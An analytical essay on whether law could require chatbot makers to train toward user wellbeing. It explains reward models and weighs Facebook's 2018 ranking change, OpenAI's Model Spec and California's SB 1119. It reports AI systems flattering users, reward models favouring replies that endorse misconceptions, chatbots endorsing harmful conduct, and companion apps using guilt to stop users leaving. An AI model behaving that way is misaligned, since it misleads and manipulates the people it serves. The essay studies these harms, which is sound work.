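The scale fits chatbots imperfectly. Instagram's engineers can make an account private without touching the ranking system, but a chatbot company often has to retrain its model to change how it responds, so even a narrow rule about suicide may change how the model is trained. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that it had worked with clinicians to retrain ChatGPT's default model, and that unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%.

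That changed how the model behaves, and adults benefited too. OpenAI wanted the model to calm people in distress and direct them to help, which goes further than blocking a topic. But a company can train a model to handle a crisis well and still, in millions of ordinary conversations, reward it for replies that users like. Only the April 2025 episode led a company to describe publicly how it weighed users' approval against its other aims, and to promise a different balance.

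eSafety found that the companion apps Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all used their users' past conversations to fine-tune their models. If a company selects conversations that kept people talking, the model may learn to prolong conversations. The regulator's findings don't show that any of the three did this. Chai reported using a "Family Friendly Score" in fine-tuning to penalise toxic replies, which shows that a small company can add a safety measure to its training objective. However, a score for family-friendly language would not penalise a chatbot for politely begging a user not to log off.

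OpenAI's rules for teenagers come closest to addressing that behaviour, because under them the model must not encourage emotional dependence. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. But when it described new evaluations for under-18s in August 2026, it listed areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, and didn't mention an evaluation for dependence. Without published results, parents can't tell how well the model follows the rule on dependence in a conversation that lasts for weeks.

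Character.AI's ban avoids the problem for teenagers by ending the conversations. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several of the families, told Nolan that the company had not addressed the features that create emotional dependence in both adults and children. She also worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who were already attached to a character. The announcement raised questions about the planned age checks and possible wider harms from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

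The company's alternative for teenagers has its own risks. Teenagers can still make stories and watch a feed of short AI-generated videos, which TIME compared to TikTok's. The change removes the risk that a character will encourage a child to self-harm in a private conversation, but it also moves the child to the kind of product that 52 attorneys general had challenged Meta over.

A ban on one app also misses much of the behaviour that worries legislators. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, only 8% had used an AI companion, but 79% had used either a companion or a general assistant. Just over half of that 79% had used one the way people use companions, for example to talk about their feelings or ask for health advice. Most of those children must have used general assistants, so how companies train those assistants matters more than who can use companion apps.

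## Could a wellbeing objective be required by law?

Age checks, timers and banned topics limit a chatbot without changing what its maker trains it to do. A wellbeing objective would go further by requiring the company to take into account how users fare, as well as how much they use or like the product, when it decides which replies to encourage. Legislators could write that duty in one sentence, but engineers could comply with it in ways that don't help users.

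### How a chatbot acquires an objective

A company trains a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and software adjusts the model's internal connections whenever it is wrong, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for Californian legislators. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to help or please anyone.

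In the second stage, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second AI system that scores each reply. The usual method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people would choose one reply over the other. If *a* and *b* are the scores of replies A and B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A reply that raters choose 60% of the time scores about 0.4 points higher than the other, and one they choose 73% of the time scores 1 point higher.

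The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This stage went wrong in OpenAI's April 2025 update. The company usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If raters choose flattering replies slightly more often than candid ones, the reward model scores flattery slightly higher, and training repeatedly reinforces that small advantage.

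Companies also use AI models as raters and give them written principles to apply. A chatbot's objective therefore depends on the instructions to raters, the reward models, the weight given to each reward model, and the tests the company uses to choose which version to release. A law about "the objective" has to specify which of these it covers.

### Research on flattery and loneliness

Raters seem to favour agreement. In 2023 Anthropic researchers led by Mrinank Sharma analysed people's choices between replies and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply they chose. They also tested Claude 2's reward model on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions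 it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. These figures show how training can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does now, because Claude 2 is several generations old.

Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, writing in *Science* in March 2026, found that chatbots endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did, even when it was deceptive, harmful or illegal. An earlier version of the paper describes tests of 11 models and two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the finding that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The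 experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they can't show how many of the quarrels lasted.

The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. A group supporting a Californian bill cited this result in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Experiments led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term, about as much as talking to another person did.

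De Freitas and colleagues also studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In a sample of 1,200 farewells across six apps, more than a third of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations would therefore reward some replies that users dislike.

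### Why "include wellbeing" is not enough

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an app that three friends have praised. A flattering reply scores 0.9 with raters but only 0.2 for its true effect on the user's wellbeing. A candid reply scores 0.7 and 0.6. The company trains the chatbot on a combined reward:

reward = rating + *k* × wellbeing

*k* is the weight given to wellbeing. The candid reply scores higher when 0.7 + 0.6*k* > 0.9 + 0.2*k*, which is true when *k* > 0.5.

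Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so the company needs a proxy. Suppose it chooses a satisfaction survey taken soon after the conversation, when the flattered user is still pleased. The flattering reply scores 0.8 on the survey and the candid one 0.5. The flattering reply now leads by 0.2 + 0.3*k*, so it wins for any *k* of zero or more.

| *k* | Flattering reply, true wellbeing | Candid reply, true wellbeing | Flattering reply, survey | Candid reply, survey |
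|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A law that requires a company only to "include wellbeing" permits every row with a *k* above zero, whichever measure the company uses. It also permits a *k* of 0.01, which would change almost nothing.

Legislators could set a minimum for *k*, the weight on wellbeing, but if the survey is the measure of wellbeing, a larger *k* only increases the flattering reply's lead. A company could also cancel out the minimum by changing the scale. If it divided every wellbeing score by ten, *k* would have to exceed 5 before the candid reply scored higher.

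A minimum wellbeing score would avoid arguments about how much weight to give wellbeing. The company could reward only replies that scored at least 0.5 and choose among them by rating. If the score measured true wellbeing, the flattering reply would fail and the candid one would win, but if it came from the survey, both would pass and the flattering reply would win again. The choice of measure therefore matters more than the formula and is harder to specify in a statute.

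### What Facebook did in 2018

Facebook has already tried something close to a wellbeing objective. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would aim to give people more "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He cited research that connecting with people one cares about can be good for wellbeing, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change.

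Pursuing this aim reduced the time people spent on Facebook. The company told investors that month that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user. But staff were also worried because people had been posting and commenting less, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021.

To rank posts, Facebook gave each one a score for meaningful interactions. According to the *Journal*, a like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely people were connected. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes would have scored 100 points, while a political post with ten long, argumentative comments would have scored 300.

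Facebook's researchers later concluded that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common in posts that people reshared. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now did better. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

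Staff proposed fixes, and in 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted reshares to boost health and political posts. Zuckerberg resisted a wider change if it would noticeably reduce the interactions Facebook was now counting. By then, the company was protecting the proxy for its own sake. That September, Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content without becoming less active.

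These documents don't show that the 2018 change made the average user less happy, since they mostly concern anger and misinformation. Facebook also denied that its ranking caused political division. But the company would have met a legal duty to include wellbeing in its objectives from the day of the announcement, and an auditor who read only the announcement would have approved. The table of points would have told the auditor much more about what the feed was likely to promote.

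### Five ways to write the duty

Legislators don't have to regulate the objective directly. The main alternatives differ in what an auditor could check and how much access the auditor would need.

| Legal form | Example for a chatbot | What an auditor could check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned feature | No romantic role-play with children | Whether the chatbot does it in test conversations | An ordinary account |
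| Required default | Two-hour daily limit | Whether a new child's account has the limit and enforces it | Test accounts, plus usage logs |
| Risk assessment | Study of emotional dependence before release | Whether the company tested for the risk and acted on the results | Internal documents, test results and staff |
| Outcome target | Less dependence among heavy users | Whether users fare better than a comparison group | User data, surveys and randomised trials |
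| Stated objective | Training must give weight to wellbeing | Which measures the company rewards and how heavily | Reward models, weights, training data and release criteria |

Compliance with a ban is easier to check for an Instagram button than for a chatbot, because a chatbot can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next. If an auditor runs 3,000 realistic test conversations and finds no violations, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A service with a million such conversations could still have up to 1,000 violations a day if it handles that many daily. Required defaults are easier to check, as noyb showed with consent banners.

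Risk assessments adapt better to new products, but a company can write a long one and change little, which was Waldman's complaint about privacy compliance.

An outcome target comes closest to what legislators care about, and a large company could measure it. In a 2018 experiment, economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. A company would need about 7,700 people using each of two versions of a chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half that size. OpenAI could recruit that many easily, but a start-up might not have enough users.

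Even that trial could miss the worst harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that, based on OpenAI's data, around 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 0.07% of the 800 million people who used it each week in late 2025, or roughly five people in a group of 7,700. An outcome target would therefore need separate measures for rare, severe harm.

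A stated objective would require the most intrusive audit. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general made a similar request, writing to AI companies to ask for policies on sycophantic output and mandatory training for the people who rate replies. This request addresses a cause of flattery, and an auditor could check compliance using rating instructions and staff records. However, the attorneys general made it only in a letter, and California's new law has no equivalent.

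### The ballot measure that came first

California's law began with a veto in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom rejected AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". His concern was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never behave harmfully.

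A week later Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, filed a ballot measure with much of the same language. It would have barred companion chatbots from putting validation of a child above the child's safety, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. This provision was close to a rule about the objective, because it ranked one aim above another. The measure would also have let children who suffered harm sue for up to $1 million each, or three times their actual losses if that was more.

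According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly restated existing law. On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. The joint measure would have required age checks, independent audits and protection against emotional dependence (Common Sense Media, 2026). But it replaced families' right to sue with enforcement by the attorney general (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026).

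Other child safety groups objected. EPIC (2026) called the protections too narrow and said a company should not write its own rules. LAist quoted a critic who pointed out that if voters approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it. OpenAI decided not to go ahead, which Fairplay (2026) welcomed on 12 February.

Legislators then used the joint measure as a starting point for two parallel bills. They passed one of them, SB 1119, at the end of August by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. They named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

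OpenAI supported the bill, even though it restored a right to sue. The threat of a stricter ballot measure may have encouraged the company to compromise, but the Raine family's lawsuit and the company's plans for a teenage version of ChatGPT also gave it reasons to. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists audits and parental tools among the requirements the company strongly supported, but not the right to sue, the two-hour limit or the rule on flattery.

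### What Adam's Law requires

The June version of SB 1119 defined sycophancy as validating users' preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement", and prohibited it when it was strong enough to impair a child's autonomy or choices. Legislators amended the bill twice in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The version they passed does not define sycophancy and instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

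The new wording is easier to test because an auditor can judge praise from a transcript, while the June definition might have required evidence about why the company trained the chatbot as it did. But the new wording covers less. If a child describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot calmly replies that the friend was entirely to blame, it has validated the child without praising them. Cheng and colleagues found harm from this kind of agreement. The June definition might have covered it, and would have brought the law closer to the wellbeing objective.

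Other clauses fill part of the gap by requiring a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest or claiming a special understanding of the child. The clause on breaks would cover many of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas studied. These rules apply from 1 July 2027.

By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The company must also turn off push notifications and, in most cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots combined, but a child could spend another two hours on a different company's. The definition of a companion chatbot can include general assistants such as ChatGPT, so two hours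 of homework help could use up the day's allowance.

The rule on memory became weaker between June and August. The earlier bill would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. The final text lets companies turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add effective safeguards. OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and said these help ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly contacted Newsom before the bill passed, but Gizmodo found it unclear whether this affected the text.

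The company must assess risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which leaves out many of the small companion apps that eSafety found had the weakest protections.

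The auditor can see all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the job. That should be enough to check the risk assessments and whether the company followed its own policies. The law does not expressly give the auditor access to reward models, raw data or staff, whereas the auditor in Meta's settlement has much broader access. A company might reasonably argue that the weights in its reward aren't relevant, because no clause regulates them.

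The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general gets a fuller summary and can obtain the report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The June version of the bill would have required an audit every year and let researchers study anonymised audit data. Legislators made the audits less frequent and dropped the provision for researchers. The rules on auditors' independence depend partly on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027, so the law contains two versions of the audit section.

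A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over failures in crisis support, default settings, notices that the chatbot is AI, and measures against harmful replies. They can recover losses and legal costs and ask for a court order. For emotional harm, they must show serious distress. They can't sue over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit, but public prosecutors can. The penalties are up to $5,000 for each affected child if the company was negligent and up to $15,000 if it acted intentionally, so one negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

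SB 1119 leaves families worse off in one respect, because it deletes the child-specific duties in SB 243, under which an injured person could claim at least $1,000 per violation. The deletion has no delayed start date, so if the bill takes effect in January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 will, chatbots will not have to remind children to take breaks from then until the new rules begin in July.

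Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026) praised SB 1119 and its parallel bill because they "go after the design". The parts of design they regulate are mainly settings and replies. The law bans certain behaviour and requires defaults and risk assessments, but it sets no outcome target or objective. A company could comply while training its chatbot to maximise return visits, as long as it took reasonable measures against the listed replies.

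### OpenAI's voluntary statement

OpenAI publishes a fuller account of its aims than the law requires. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Two of the values in OpenAI's Model Spec come close to wellbeing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to make sense of a situation, reach their own decisions and carry them out. A model shows care by considering the situation of anyone its work affects and by doing that work dependably. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent, which means helping people pursue what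 matters to them. This goes beyond following instructions literally, but it still starts from what users want, which may include more flattery once they have been flattered.

The Model Spec covers adults as well as children and can address situations that legislators didn't foresee. But it describes behaviour, not the reward that produces it, so a company could adopt all five values and still choose a poor proxy for each. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not fully follow the new version and is exploring new training methods.

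Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Hard cases matter most for wellbeing, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide, but people may disagree about whether it should comfort a lonely person forty nights in a row.

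OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it judged success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people finished what they came to do. It added that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and they can rise either because a tool is useful or because its users have become dependent on it.

A voluntary statement can have some legal force, because a company that misdescribes its product can be sued for deception, as Meta was in New Mexico. But the Model Spec mostly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is harder to prove false than a claim about how they do behave. OpenAI can also rewrite it at any time. The company has good reason to keep that freedom, since it may learn that one of its rules is harmful, but users can't rely on promises it can withdraw.

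### Objections to a legal duty

Many adults would resent a chatbot that put a regulator's idea of their wellbeing ahead of what they asked for. The people who complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o had chosen the warmer model, and some of them may have been right about what helped them. A law could accommodate these preferences by measuring wellbeing through users' later judgments and letting adults choose a different style. These measures would not protect someone whose delusion made them grateful that the chatbot agreed with them, so the law would still need some fixed limits.

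California mostly avoids the problem by protecting only children, whom the law already restricts in many ways. But a company can apply the children's protections to everyone instead of determining users' ages, so an adult could face the two-hour limit until the company actually knew that the user wasn't a child.

In the United States, free speech may be a greater obstacle. A rule against excessive praise concerns what a chatbot says, so it is more open to a free speech challenge than a rule about notifications. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but only at that early stage. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A reward based on return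 visits seems closer to those feeds than to an editor's judgment. A court might still decide that a duty to reward some replies over others regulates their content, as the New Mexico judge feared with Meta's ranking.

Legislators could instead require companies only to disclose their objectives, but that has legal risks too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report numerical weights and test results would involve fewer contested opinions, so it might have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

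The research on loneliness gives companies good reason to say that nobody agrees on how to measure wellbeing. A chatbot might comfort someone tonight and leave them with fewer friends next year, and no formula can settle how to compare the two. Regulators could still act on narrower measures without a complete theory of wellbeing, starting with signs that most people would accept as bad, such as users trying to cut down and failing, or no longer seeing friends. Companies could dispute whether the chatbot was responsible, so randomised comparisons between versions would be worth requiring.

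Any measure that affects a company's legal position also gives the company a reason to improve the number instead of the product. The company might survey users when they are happiest, leave out those who quit, or train the chatbot to do well on the regulator's test. Using several measures and letting the auditor choose some without notice would make this harder. An auditor could also survey users directly, weeks after their conversations.

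The law could go further and make the company test its own proxy. Before release, the company would have to state which measure of wellbeing it rewards and how heavily, and predict how users would fare several months later. The auditor would then compare the prediction with outcomes in a randomised sample. In the worked example, the survey would fail this test if the flattered users turned out worse off than the others. Facebook's staff discovered the faults in their points system in a similar way, by studying what it promoted, but no rule required the company to publish their findings or act on them.
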